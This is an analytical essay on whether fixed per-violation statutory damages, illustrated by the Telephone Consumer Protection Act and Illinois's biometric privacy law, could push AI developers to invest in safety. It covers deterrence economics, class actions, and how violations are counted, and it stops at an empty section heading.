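# Per-violation statutory damages as an incentive for AI developers to invest in safety

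## Fixed damages for each violation, and the two laws that show how they work

Statutory damages are sums that a statute fixes in advance and that a plaintiff who wins a lawsuit can collect without proving the amount of their losses. Some American statutes attach the sum to each violation, so a company that breaks the rule ten thousand times owes the sum ten thousand times. An AI developer that owed $1,000 for every breach of a safety duty might spend more on safety, for example by testing its systems harder before selling them. But it might also restructure its operations so that the duty no longer applied, or treat the payments as a cost of doing business.

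Two laws, neither written with AI in mind, provide the fullest American record of how firms behave under per-violation liability, in which a firm owes damages for each violation. The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts automated calls, texts and faxes. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) covers fingerprints, face scans and similar data.

### Four kinds of payment

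Suppose a shop's machine calls a woman's mobile phone and plays a recorded advertisement that she never agreed to receive, using up twenty cents of her prepaid credit. Compensatory damages would repay the twenty cents she lost. If the shop had behaved outrageously, for example by calling every night after she begged it to stop, a court might add punitive damages, which serve to deter and punish and generally exceed the value of the harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages Awards* (2010). Nobody knows the size of a punitive award beforehand, though the Constitution limits it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2003) rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages to plaintiffs whose full compensation was $1 million.

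Statutory damages go to the victim, as compensation does, but the amount does not depend on the victim's loss. Under the TCPA, the woman would receive $500 whether the call cost her twenty cents or nothing. A civil penalty would go to the government.

About a dozen federal statutes offer damages of this sort, according to *Emerging Issues in Statutory Damages*, an overview by the law firm Jones Day. *The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (Waller, Heidtke and Stewart, 2014), a history of that law, quotes a federal appeals court's 2001 explanation of why legislatures provide them. The court said that many breaches of consumer law cause so little measurable injury that proving the loss would cost more than the loss itself, which would make a right to sue for it worthless. It added that one could think of statutory damages as a "bounty system", in which Congress rewards people for helping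 to enforce its laws.

### Who brings the suit

Fixed damages can act as a bounty only if someone can claim them. A private right of action lets individuals, and not only officials, sue over a breach of a statute. Without one, only government bodies can enforce the law, and they may lack the will or the money, according to *Private Enforcement of Legal Rights*, a policy statement from AARP, the American association for older people.

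Even with a private right of action, it makes little sense to hire a lawyer to recover $500. American procedure gets around this with class actions, in which one lawsuit decides the claims of many people against the same defendant, and contingency fees. Under a contingency fee, as Scobie and Edwards (2026) describe it in *Litigation 2026*, the lawyer takes a percentage of whatever the client recovers, and nothing if the case fails. If the percentage were a third, the woman's claim would earn her lawyer about $167. If the shop's machine had placed the same call to 10,000 people, a class action on behalf of all of them would still seek only $500 for the woman, but the shop would face $5 million in damages, and the lawyer's third of a complete victory would be nearly $1.7 million.

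### The Telephone Consumer Protection Act

By the late 1980s, machines could dial numbers and play recordings without a human caller, and fax machines used their owners' paper to print any advertisement sent to them. In the findings that accompany the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, Congress reported that more than 300,000 telephone solicitors called more than 18 million Americans every day. Over half the states already had laws against some of these practices, but telemarketers could evade them by calling from another state, which was the main argument for a federal law.

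In *Mims v. Arrow Financial Services, LLC* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court identified four practices that the Act forbids. The first is using an automatic dialing system, or an artificial or prerecorded voice, to call a mobile phone, an emergency line or a hospital patient without the prior express consent of the person called. The second is playing artificial or prerecorded messages to home telephones without the same consent. The third is sending unsolicited advertisements by fax, and the fourth is using automatic dialing in a way that ties up two or more lines of a business at once. The Act defines an automatic dialing system as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. Later interpretation extended the Act to text messages.

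Whether a recorded call to a mobile phone is lawful depends mainly on consent. Outside emergencies and some exemptions, the call is unlawful unless the person agreed to it beforehand, however useful the message. Congress let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates telephony, make exceptions for some calls. In 1992 the FCC exempted callers who had an "established business relationship" with the person called. Waller and colleagues point out that a company could then call a household's line with recorded messages merely because someone there had asked about its products.

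A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for an order to stop the calls and for their actual monetary loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. If the defendant acted willfully or knowingly, the court has discretion to award up to three times that amount, or $1,500 per violation where the $500 figure applies.

A separate part of the Act sets different rules for sales calls to people who have asked not to receive them. A person can sue only after receiving more than one call from the same entity within twelve months, the damages are "up to" $500, and a company has a defense if it set up reasonable procedures, with due care, to prevent such calls. The provision on recorded calls contains no such defense. This difference matters if damages are meant to encourage care, because a company that checks its lists conscientiously and still plays a recording to the wrong mobile phone owes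 $500, while the same diligence could excuse it entirely in a do-not-call case.

The FCC can also enforce the Act by imposing forfeitures, which are civil penalties payable to the United States, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents over a pattern of unlawful calls. But Waller and colleagues read the Act as designed from the outset to rely mainly on private suits. Senator Ernest Hollings, who sponsored the bill, envisioned consumers suing in small claims court without a lawyer. He described the damages as "fair to both the consumer and the telemarketer", and warned that the bill would fail in its purpose if a lawyer cost more than the claim was worth. The Act does not provide for a losing defendant to pay the winner's legal fees.

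The suits that reached federal court, by contrast, were mostly class actions, in which lawyers sought larger sums on behalf of many clients. In *Mims*, a case about a debt collector's repeated calls to a man's mobile phone, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether private TCPA claims belonged only in state courts. The debt collector predicted a flood of $500 claims if federal courts took them too. The justices thought this unrealistic, since filing a federal suit then cost $350, and they looked up what had happened in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin since 2005, when the federal appeals court for those states had allowed such cases. Defendants had moved 65 TCPA cases from state to federal court, all of them class actions. Plaintiffs had started another 26 in federal court, of which 24 were class actions. The search could not find people who sued in small claims court and stayed there, as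 Hollings had hoped they would, so it is little help in estimating how many did.

### The Biometric Information Privacy Act

When Illinois passed BIPA in 2008, companies were testing payment by finger scan in the state's grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. In the findings that open the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), the legislature worried that people cannot replace a leaked fingerprint the way they can a leaked social security number. The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand geometry or face geometry. It excludes ordinary photographs and does not apply to government agencies or many banks.

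Before a private company collects such data, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long. It must also obtain a written release, meaning the person's informed written consent. A 2024 amendment expressly allowed electronic signatures, and an employer may make signing the release a condition of the job. A company that holds the data must publish a policy with a schedule for destroying them once the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. The company may not sell the data, faces restrictions on passing them on, and must store them with the reasonable care usual in its industry.

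Anyone "aggrieved" by a BIPA violation can sue. A negligent violation costs the company $1,000 and a reckless or intentional one $5,000, or the person's actual damages if those are greater. Unlike the TCPA, BIPA lets the winner recover attorneys' fees. After a dispute over whether every scan counted as a separate violation, the 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind.

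Texas and Washington also had biometric laws, but only the state attorney general could enforce them, according to *Emerging Biometric Laws* (Swaminathan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019), a briefing by lawyers who advise companies. The Illinois law could be enforced only through private suits.

Much therefore depended on the word "aggrieved", which the legislature had not defined. The Illinois Supreme Court settled its meaning in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019). The case arose from a school trip to an amusement park, for which Stacy Rosenbach bought her 14-year-old son Alexander a season pass in 2014. According to her complaint, the park scanned his thumb when he collected the pass, and used the thumbprint together with a card to admit him. When she asked him at home for the paperwork, he said there was none, because the park did "it all by fingerprint now". Neither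 had received a written notice or signed a release. Alexander never returned to the park, which kept his thumbprint.

The complaint did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the thumbprint. Six Flags argued that a person with no injury beyond the missing paperwork could not sue, and an intermediate court agreed, calling this a "technical violation". The state's highest court unanimously reversed, relying on its 1913 definition, under which a person is aggrieved when someone invades their legal right, whether or not they lose money. It also observed that the legislature could require actual damage when it wanted to, as it had in the state's consumer fraud statute. BIPA gives people the power to refuse before a company takes their data. A company that never asks removes that power, which in the court's view is the harm the law exists to prevent.

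The judges then turned to deterrence. They wrote that companies have the "strongest possible incentive to conform to the law" when they face liability without proof of further injury, and that compliance should not be hard, since the expense is likely to be insignificant compared with the harm avoided. This is about as direct a statement of the theory behind statutory damages as a court has given, but it is an assumption. The case had come up on a motion to dismiss, so the judges took the alleged facts as true and had no evidence about how companies respond to such liability or what compliance costs.

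*Rosenbach* governs what the Illinois statute requires, but federal courts impose a further condition, which the U.S. Supreme Court tightened in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered concrete harm, and a violation of a federal statute alone is not enough (Duke University, 2021). Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid this requirement by suing in state court. Swaminathan and colleagues report that two people who sued Google under BIPA over face recognition in photographs lost in federal court for lack of concrete injury, then refiled their claims in a state court in Chicago.

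### Phone calls, fingerprints and AI safety

The two laws are useful for studying incentives largely because they are simple. Both mainly require companies to ask people first, which they can do with a form or a tick-box. The forbidden acts are discrete and leave traces, since telephone systems log calls and time clocks log scans. Both laws have also led to many lawsuits. Federal TCPA cases rose from 14 in 2007 to 4,392 in 2017, according to figures the law professor Daniel Solove gave on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, a federal appeals court in August 2026 listed standard BIPA disputes involving an employee who scanned a finger to see her pay stubs, another who clocked in by hand scan, and a third who paid a cafeteria vending machine.

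Safety duties for AI are seldom this clear, least of all for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. For example, a developer might have a duty to use reasonable care that its model does not help someone attack a power grid. Meeting that duty takes research whose result the developer cannot know in advance, rather than a completed form, and experts may disagree afterwards about whether the developer did enough. It is also unclear whether violations would be counted by model release, by user, or by dangerous answer.

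The harm also differs. An unwanted call is a small nuisance that happens millions of times, and $500 is generous compensation for each one. A failure at a frontier developer might happen once and do far more damage than any fixed sum per person would cover. Both statutes depend on consent, which would not protect the victims of an attack resulting from such a failure, since they may never have used the model or heard of the company.

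Each statute has one provision that more closely resembles a safety duty. The TCPA gives a defense to companies with reasonable procedures for preventing do-not-call violations, and BIPA requires reasonable care in storing data. To apply either provision, a court has to judge how well a company behaved, whereas under the rest of the two laws it can mostly check whether someone consented and count the times the company acted without consent.

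## Why fixed damages might make firms take more care

The Illinois Supreme Court remarked in *Rosenbach* that liability without proof of injury gives companies the strongest incentive to obey the law. The economic argument behind that remark rests on several claims. Firms compare the cost of a precaution with the liability it would avoid. People who suffer small harms rarely sue unless the law offers them a fixed sum. Even then, most violations never lead to payment, so the sum must exceed the harm to make up for the violations that go unpaid, and the legislature has chosen a figure near the right size. Firms can also foresee what would count as a violation and prevent it. Each of these claims has critics. If some are wrong, fixed damages may still make firms more careful, but there is no reason to expect the right amount of care.

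### Comparing precautions with liability

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, uses the example of a firm with a 1% chance of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could limit the damage to $5 million by altering its operations. This would save society $10,000 on average, so the alteration is worth making if it costs less than that. If the firm were certain to pay for any damage it did, it would also save $10,000 in expected liability, and would make the right choice out of self-interest. If it had a one-in-four chance of having to pay, it would save only $2,500, and would reject a $6,000 alteration that would benefit society.

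However, the executives who make a corporation's decisions may have left by the time a lawsuit over those decisions ends. Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?*, a paper that an endowment of the American trial lawyers' association helped to fund, replies that companies can delay or take back executives' pay. Most already do so, he says, for example with stock options that vest over time. He adds that executives who ignored lawsuits for this reason would ignore lost customers too, which few critics of class actions believe. This second reply is weaker because lost sales can show up within months, while a class action may take years, so an executive focused on the short term could respond to lost sales but still ignore lawsuits.

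Some evidence suggests that firms respond to the threat of lawsuits. Fitzpatrick describes a 1981 study of white bread prices in American cities, which used the markup over the cost of ingredients as a sign of price fixing. Larger federal enforcement budgets had no effect on markups until 1972, when bakers began to face private class actions whose settlements were almost ten times the government's fines. He also cites four studies in which the threat of securities class actions made companies more open or more honest with shareholders. A fifth, comparing the United States with Canada, found the opposite. These cases involved large financial losses, so they support the claim that firms respond to expensive lawsuits, but they don't show whether damages of $500 per phone call produce the right response.

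### Bringing small claims to court

If unwanted calls cost 10,000 people twenty cents each and the law offered only compensation, their claims in a class action would total $2,000, too little to pay a lawyer for the work. Combining claims is therefore no substitute for fixed damages when individual losses are this small.

Some people with fixed claims of $500 or $1,500 could profitably sue alone, so it is less obvious that they need class actions. Public Citizen's *Positive-value claims and class-action deterrence* includes the abstract of a paper on such claims by the law professor Keith Hylton. In his model, each victim has a reason to let someone else sue first, and this reason grows with the number of victims. The chance that any particular victim sues falls toward zero, and firms comply less than they should, though deterrence does not collapse. Class actions improve deterrence because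 no victim has to wait for another. It is uncertain how well this model describes unwanted calls, since a person who waits for a neighbor to win does not receive $500 as a result, but may learn whether the claim is any good.

Rosenberg and Spier give a different reason, which seems to fit the TCPA better. A company facing 10,000 separate suits over the same dialing equipment can spend heavily on proving it is lawful, because the result will help in every case. It would not make sense for a single plaintiff to spend more than the $500 at stake. Separate suits therefore favor the defendant, and a class action lets the plaintiffs spend on the same scale.

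However, the lawyers who run class actions have their own interests. *An Economic Interpretation of Rule 23(b)(3)* (2026), which concerns the federal rule for class actions over money, argues that lawyers can profit from defining a class too broadly. *Preventing Class Action Sellouts* warns of the opposite danger, that a defendant can pay too little by agreeing to a higher fee for the lawyer in exchange for a smaller payment to the class. Both problems are plausible, and together they make it hard to predict a firm's payment from its number of violations.

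### Harm divided by the chance of paying

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harm, damages should ordinarily exceed it only when the wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The standard formula makes this exact. If *h* is the harm from a violation and *p* is the probability that the firm will have to pay for it, the efficient damages are

*D* = *h* / *p*.

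The firm then expects to pay *p* × *D* = *h*, the harm it does, so it will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

The efficient amount of damages is sensitive to the chance of payment. Suppose, for illustration, that an unwanted call does $5 of harm and that 1% of such calls lead to payment. The formula gives $5 / 0.01 = $500, the amount set in the TCPA. If a class action raises the chance of payment to 50%, the efficient amount falls to $10. At $500 per call, the firm would then expect to pay $250 for each call, or fifty times the harm.

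| Chance of payment | Efficient damages for $5 of harm | Expected payment if damages are $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | $5 |
| 10% | $50 | $50 |
| 50% | $10 | $250 |

The chance that a firm will have to pay damages depends partly on their size. Hylton and Miceli (2002), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, imagine that one victim in ten sues and that the law therefore multiplies damages by ten. If the larger award persuades every victim to sue, the firm pays ten times the total harm. This is a serious difficulty for statutory damages, because legislatures defend them both as a bounty that encourages people to sue and as a correction for how few do. The correction should be smaller if the bounty leads more victims to sue.

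Hylton and Miceli use data on American injury lawsuits to estimate that the deterrent multiplier should be roughly two, though they call this figure preliminary. Their model assumes that victims know who harmed them and fail to sue only because suing is costly. An illegal robocaller with a disguised number may be far harder to reach than a careless driver, which would justify a much higher multiplier. But the same $500 in damages applies to a retailer that calls under its own name.

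Another limitation of a fixed sum is that a firm can't reduce what it owes by making its violations milder, as it could if damages depended on the harm. Craswell points out that under a constant penalty, the firm benefits only from lowering its chance of paying. Under the TCPA, for example, a company owes less if it makes fewer unlawful calls, but it owes $500 per call whether its recorded advertisement lasts a minute or ten seconds.

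Dividing the harm by the chance of payment can therefore give the wrong penalty even when everybody knows the harm and the probabilities. In Craswell's leak example, suppose that altering the plant also lowers the chance of payment after a leak from 25% to 20%. The right constant penalty is then $20 million, but the formula gives $24 million for the unaltered plant and $25 million for the altered one. If the chance fell only to 24%, the right constant penalty would be $100 million, because the firm would gain very little from the alteration under a smaller one. No legislature could set a penalty precisely enough to account for such small differences in probability.

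Statutory damages also face a fairness objection. Copyright law lets courts award up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes. *The Wrongs of Copyright's Statutory Damages* accepts that a 1% chance of enforcement is the most plausible reason for hundredfold damages, but argues that the few people who pay then bear a burden that belongs to everyone who infringed. It compares this to taxing only 1% of users because collecting from the rest would be a nuisance. It also objects to weighing a person's loss of her house against tiny benefits spread over millions of people. The argument is about individuals, and it is much weaker when the defendant is a large company whose shareholders divide the loss, though it remains fairly strong for a small family firm.

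### Whether $500 is near the right size

In *Does the Telephone Consumer Protection Act Violate Due Process as Applied?*, Sidak (2016) makes the most specific attack on the amount. He assumed that dealing with an unwanted call, text or fax takes ten seconds, which is worth 6.8 cents at the average American wage of $24.62 an hour. He then added what the recipient paid to receive the message, which was nothing for a landline call, 4.5 cents for a call to a prepaid mobile phone, 22 cents for a text and 63.9 cents for a four-page fax. The total harm ranged from 6.8 to 70.7 cents, so damages of $500 to $1,500 are 706 to 22,058 times that harm.

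Sidak's conclusion is about the constitutional limits on such awards, and his comparison leaves out the chance that a violator will have to pay. When that chance is included, his estimates imply that $500 is the efficient sum if violators pay for about one in 7,350 unlawful landline calls, or one in 707 unlawful faxes. These rates are low but not absurd, since a machine can place more than a thousand calls a day and most recipients hang up. Damages that are a large multiple of the harm therefore do not necessarily deter too much. They become a problem once a class action covers most of a company's calls, because the chance of payment may then be thousands of times higher than the rate at which $500 is efficient.

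Sidak's estimate of the harm is also open to doubt. Measuring it as ten seconds of wages leaves out annoyance and the interruption of a conversation or a nap. The $5 in the worked example equals about twelve minutes of an average worker's time, which is high for one call, though perhaps not for one that wakes a night-shift nurse. Sidak concedes that a call which distracts a driver could do harm equal to or greater than the statutory damages. He also cites an estimate that the national do-not-call list is worth between $60 million and $3.6 billion a year to consumers, but that range is too wide to narrow the estimate of harm much.

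One court, quoted by Jones Day, defended the TCPA's sum by saying that Congress may choose an amount reflecting "the injury to the public as well as to the individual." This is a fair point about harms nobody can sue over, such as people no longer answering calls from unknown numbers. But it is a poor reason for a high sum if the public means the other class members, who already collect $500 each.

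BIPA's $1,000 is even harder to assess. The Illinois Supreme Court identified the harm as losing the power to refuse, which cannot be valued using a wage rate or phone bill. The figure may be too high or too low, but the formula cannot determine which without a value for *h*.

### Foreseeing and preventing violations

Damages cannot improve a firm's decision if the firm doesn't foresee that they might result. Some critics of class actions think firms usually don't. Fitzpatrick responds with a survey in which Linda Simard, a law professor, asked the chief lawyers of the Fortune 500 companies whether they could have predicted the class actions they had faced. They reported a moderate or high ability to do so more than 90% of the time for some types of suit, but 25% of the time for suits based on an entirely new legal theory. These lawyers worked for some of America's largest companies and were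 judging their own foresight in retrospect, so the figures may overstate how well firms can predict class actions.

Smaller businesses, however, may not know the penalty exists. Sidak quotes Judge Richard Posner, who wrote that many TCPA violators "have never heard of this obscure statute." The case concerned a California furnishings wholesaler with three employees and annual sales of half a million dollars. Allowing a class action over its faxed advertisements had turned a dispute worth at most $3,000 into one worth $11.11 million. If an owner first learns about the penalty from the complaint, it cannot have influenced the decision to send the faxes, although reports of the case might influence other wholesalers.

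A company may also know about the statute without knowing what it forbids. In 2015 the FCC tried to clarify what counts as an automatic dialing system, and a federal appeals court called the result "hardly a model of clarity." Sidak thought virtually any telephone or computer might qualify. A company may not fully control its compliance either, since it may be liable for unlawful calls by a contractor it hired. That liability gives it a reason to choose and supervise contractors carefully, but the company cannot listen to every call.

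### Over-deterrence

Over-deterrence occurs when the threat of liability leads firms to spend more on avoiding it than the avoided harm is worth, or to drop useful activities. It depends on how firms behave as well as how much they pay. Justia's *The Efficiency of the Tort System as a Mechanism for Deterrence* observes that excessive awards may cause firms to overspend on precautions only if they can find enough promising precautions to buy. Over-deterrence takes three forms, which have different remedies.

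Fixed damages that exceed the harm can lead firms to take too much care. A firm that expects to pay $250 in damages for a call that does $5 of harm will spend $40 to prevent it, which is $35 more than the harm avoided.

A firm can also abandon an activity. Suppose a pharmacy plays recorded reminders to customers whose medicine is ready. Each reminder is worth $3 to the pharmacy and the customer together, and one in fifty reaches a stranger because the number has changed hands. The average harm is ten cents per reminder, but the expected liability is $5, so the pharmacy stops calling and its customers lose a useful service. Jones Day gives a real example from copyright law. The maker of ReplayTV, a video recorder that could skip commercials, went bankrupt after two years of litigation, and the company that bought the technology removed the disputed features. Litigation costs and legal uncertainty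 also contributed, so the case does not isolate the effect of statutory damages.

Finally, both sides spend money on disputes. Hylton and Miceli construct a case in which this spending cancels the benefit of care. A $20 precaution reduces the chance of a $100 injury from 75% to 25%, so it saves more than it costs. Without lawsuits, the injurer does not take the precaution, and the average cost to society is $75. With lawsuits, the injurer takes it, but each remaining injury leads to a suit that costs each side $61, which raises the average cost to $75.50. The two totals are deliberately close, and cheaper litigation or more effective precautions would reverse the result.

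Research on product liability suggests that liability encourages safety up to a point. Fitzpatrick reports that the economists Viscusi and Moore found more spending on product research in industries with heavier liability, and took this as a sign that liability encourages safety. In other work, they found that the effect may fade or reverse when liability grows too large.

### How negligence and willfulness tiers change the incentive

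A legislature that cannot work out the right amount of damages can instead make only firms that fall short of a legal standard pay them. Craswell explains that if a firm that met the standard could be certain of owing nothing, the penalty could in theory be infinite without causing excess precaution, because the firm could always avoid it by complying. This works only if the standard demands the right amount of care and courts apply it without mistakes.

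Suppose a company makes 1,000 unlawful calls a year. Each call does $5 of harm and carries an expected payment of $250. Checking the company's list against records of reassigned numbers would cost $3,000 and prevent 800 calls, avoiding $4,000 of harm. A second round of checks would cost $2,000 and prevent another 100 calls, avoiding $500 of harm. If the company must pay however careful it was, the second round saves it $25,000 in liability, so it will spend $2,000 to avoid $500 of harm. Under a negligence rule that requires only the first round, the company will stop after that round. But if courts wrongly find a careful company negligent one time in ten, the second round saves it $2,500, which is more than the checks cost, so the company again has reason to pay for them.

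The TCPA makes a company pay for unlawful recorded calls even if it was careful, while the Act's do-not-call rule is closer to a negligence rule. BIPA sets damages only for violations that are at least negligent. This should protect a company that made a real effort to comply, but a company that never asked for consent would have difficulty showing that it was careful.

Copyright law reduces the minimum award from $750 to $200 for innocent infringers, who had no reason to know they were infringing. *The Wrongs of Copyright's Statutory Damages* argues that deterrence cannot justify even the $200, because it makes no sense to discourage people who were already behaving reasonably. That argument seems too strong for companies operating at scale. Charging a careful caller for the errors it still makes gives it a reason to consider them when deciding how many calls to make, and this does no damage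 if the expected charge equals the harm those errors cause.

Higher damages for willful violations are harder to justify as deterrence than they first appear. The same article argues that once damages are large enough to make prevention worthwhile, adding more for a guilty state of mind serves only retribution. *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo, 2010) likewise holds that the extra amount should depend on whether the defendant has escaped liability before, not on how offensive the conduct was. Willfulness may still be a useful proxy for the chance of escaping liability, because someone who knowingly breaks the law is more likely to hide it, and a lower chance of being held liable calls for higher damages. Polinsky and Shavell also allow that large awards may be needed to remove the illicit gains some people get from malicious acts.

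A willfulness tier also has to be limited to conduct that no one could mistake for a careful firm's. Courts have not always kept it that narrow. Jones Day notes that they have found willful copyright infringement even where the defendant had a plausible defense that failed. According to *The Wrongs of Copyright's Statutory Damages*, the overwhelming majority of copyright plaintiffs allege willfulness, but courts find it in only a small fraction of the cases that plaintiffs win in court. Most cases settle before any such finding, and a cautious defendant may pay more to settle because the higher tier is available, even if it was only negligent.

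## What counts as one violation

Suppose an employee scans a fingerprint four times a day, on arriving at work, before and after lunch, and on leaving. That makes 1,000 scans over 250 working days. If the employer negligently failed to obtain a written release, it owes $1,000 per violation under BIPA. The employer owes this employee $1,000 if a court counts one violation per person, or $1 million if it counts one per scan. Counting scans instead of people raises the total far more than proof of recklessness, which would multiply it by five.

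The unit of violation can also make liability depend on details unrelated to the harm. *Concurrent Damages* (Huang 2014) describes a contractor that sent the US government more than 9,000 invoices under one tainted contract worth $3 million. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, set a minimum penalty for every invoice, and the total passed $50 million. Over two years, monthly billing would have produced 24 violations and twice-yearly billing only four. The trial judge would have counted a single violation if the statute had allowed it, but he decided that the mandatory total was an unconstitutionally excessive fine and awarded nothing.

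### Every scan as a separate claim

BIPA originally had no rule for counting repeated scans. The Illinois Supreme Court addressed the issue in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023). Latrina Cothron had worked since 2004 for White Castle, a hamburger chain that made employees scan a fingerprint to see their pay stubs and use its computers. An outside vendor checked each scan. Cothron alleged that the chain did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect.

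White Castle replied that Cothron had sued too late, because her only claim arose in 2008, with her first scan under the Act. Cothron argued that every scan created a new claim, so she could still sue over the recent ones. The dispute was about a deadline, but treating every scan as a new claim would also multiply the number of claims she could bring.

The court agreed with Cothron, four to three. BIPA forbids companies to "collect" or "capture" a fingerprint without consent, and the majority thought a company could do either more than once. White Castle's system captured a new print at each scan and compared it with a stored copy. The majority also counted each transmission to the vendor as a separate violation. White Castle argued that because BIPA bans collection by a company "unless it first" informs the person and obtains a release, the ban covers only the first collection. The majority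 read "first" to mean that companies must ask before collecting. It also noted that White Castle already had Cothron's print before 2008, so the scan that supposedly started the limitations period was itself a routine check against the stored copy.

White Castle estimated that a class of up to 9,500 current and former employees could claim more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. The majority answered that courts must apply clear statutory language even when the consequences are harsh. It also repeated the referring federal appeals court's concern that companies would have "little incentive to course correct and comply" if later violations had no legal consequences.

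However, the majority added that damages under BIPA appear to be discretionary, since the Act says a winning party "may" recover them. A trial judge could therefore choose an amount that compensated the class and deterred future violations without destroying the business. That amount could be far less than White Castle's theoretical exposure of $17 billion, which was the number of alleged violations multiplied by the statutory sum. The majority also suggested that the legislature clarify its intentions about damages.

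Justice Overstreet, writing for the dissenters, argued that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once. He compared it to telling someone your middle name, which discloses it only the first time, however often you repeat it. He also objected that employees would gain by waiting to sue while their scans accumulated, and would lose nothing, since the later scans did them no further harm. The deadline for suing limits this gain, because an employee who waits long enough loses the claim for an old scan with each new one.

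His other example, which is harder to answer, shows that counting each scan can make the worse violation much cheaper. A company that deliberately sold someone's fingerprint to a stranger would owe $5,000, while an employer that used the same print to unlock a computer could owe hundreds or thousands of times as much. Overstreet thought even one award of $1,000 per employee, or $9.5 million for White Castle, would be enough to make companies comply.

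### One recovery per person

The Illinois legislature responded with Senate Bill 2979, which took effect in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which that person can receive "at most, one recovery." A similar limit covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The employee with 1,000 scans can therefore recover $1,000 from the employer for collecting them, or $5,000 if the employer was reckless.

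The amendment may still allow more than one award per person. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026), in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*, warn the companies they advise that different collection methods or recipients may lead to separate awards. The amendment also doesn't expressly limit damages for lacking a destruction policy, profiting from the data or failing to protect it. An employer with a fingerprint clock and a face scanner, each run by a different vendor that receives the data, might owe four awards per worker. That gives the employer a reason to use fewer methods and share data with fewer companies, which probably also reduces the risk of a leak. Counting only scans or people would not provide this incentive.

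Fewer people filed BIPA suits after the amendment, but the sums at stake can still reach billions of dollars when a company has millions of users. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, describes a class action in which as many as 6.5 million people could seek $5,000 each. The plaintiffs allege that Apple's Photos app made a "faceprint" of people in users' pictures without consent. Apple says it cannot access the data or tell who appears in an album. By comparison, $5,000 for each of White Castle's 9,500 employees would total $47.5 million.

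### Lawsuits already under way

The legislature did not specify whether the new limit applied to cases filed before August 2024. Three federal trial judges in Illinois held that it did not apply. In one case, Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the Union Pacific railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. He could claim $7.5 million at $5,000 per scan, but only $5,000 under the new limit. Another was a proposed class action with billions of dollars at stake.

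Under Illinois law, substantive changes to a law generally apply only to future conduct, but procedural changes, including changes to remedies, can apply to pending cases. The employees argued that the amendment was substantive because it reduced the damages for things their employers had already done. The employers replied that it changed only what a plaintiff could recover. One of the trial judges reversed an earlier ruling before deciding for the employee, according to the law firm Paul Hastings in *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*. When the cases reached the federal appeals court, a judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change," according to Law360's page on *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

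On April 1, 2026, the appeals court ruled for the employers. The legislature had changed BIPA's section on damages but not the companies' duties, which suggested that the amendment concerned remedies. The court also relied on the remark in *Cothron* that damages are discretionary. According to the law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), the judges reasoned that plaintiffs had not lost a particular sum because they were never guaranteed one. They read *Cothron* as deciding when claims arise, which left open how many awards a person could receive.

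Illinois courts do not have to follow this ruling, because it is a federal court's prediction of how the state's highest court would decide. The law firm Thompson Coburn noted after the decision, in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*, that the state's appellate courts had not yet addressed the issue. Duffy and colleagues at the same firm still considered it unsettled in state court in late June. The smaller count may also leave some claims below the minimum for a federal lawsuit, which is $75,000 for many individual claims and $5 million for many class actions. An employer that won the smaller count in federal court could therefore end up in a state court free to apply the larger one.

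A limit on damages for past scans cannot change how an employer made them, but it may affect what companies expect in the future. A company that has seen a $7.5 million claim fall to $5,000 has some reason to doubt that it will ever pay the full amount a statute seems to allow.

### Calls and text messages

The TCPA still counts calls. Someone who receives twenty unlawful recorded calls can claim $10,000, even if they all come from one company and advertise the same product. Counting calls is easier to justify than counting scans because each call interrupts the person again. The harm may still vary between calls, since the tenth could lead the person to block the number or could wake a baby.

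More basically, it is unclear whether a text message counts at all under the do-not-call rules. A person can sue under those rules only after receiving more than one "telephone call." Courts generally followed the FCC in treating texts as calls, but in June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts need not accept the agency's interpretation of the TCPA.

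Trial courts soon disagreed about whether do-not-call claims can be based on text messages, and the split continued into 2026. In July 2025 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed such claims in *Jones v. Blackstone Medical Services*, reasoning that text messaging did not exist when Congress wrote the provision in 1991 and that people today do not use "telephone call" to mean a text. A federal judge in Oregon allowed a similar claim to proceed the same month in *Wilson v. Skopos Financial*.

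A company that sends 10,000 texts in breach of the do-not-call rules could owe up to $5 million in one court and nothing under those rules in another. The narrower reading also gives telemarketers a reason to switch from voice calls to texts, although the separate restrictions on automatic dialing might still apply. The switch might do some good because a text is less intrusive than a ringing phone, but a company that owes no damages for texts could send far more of them.

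### Letting awards overlap

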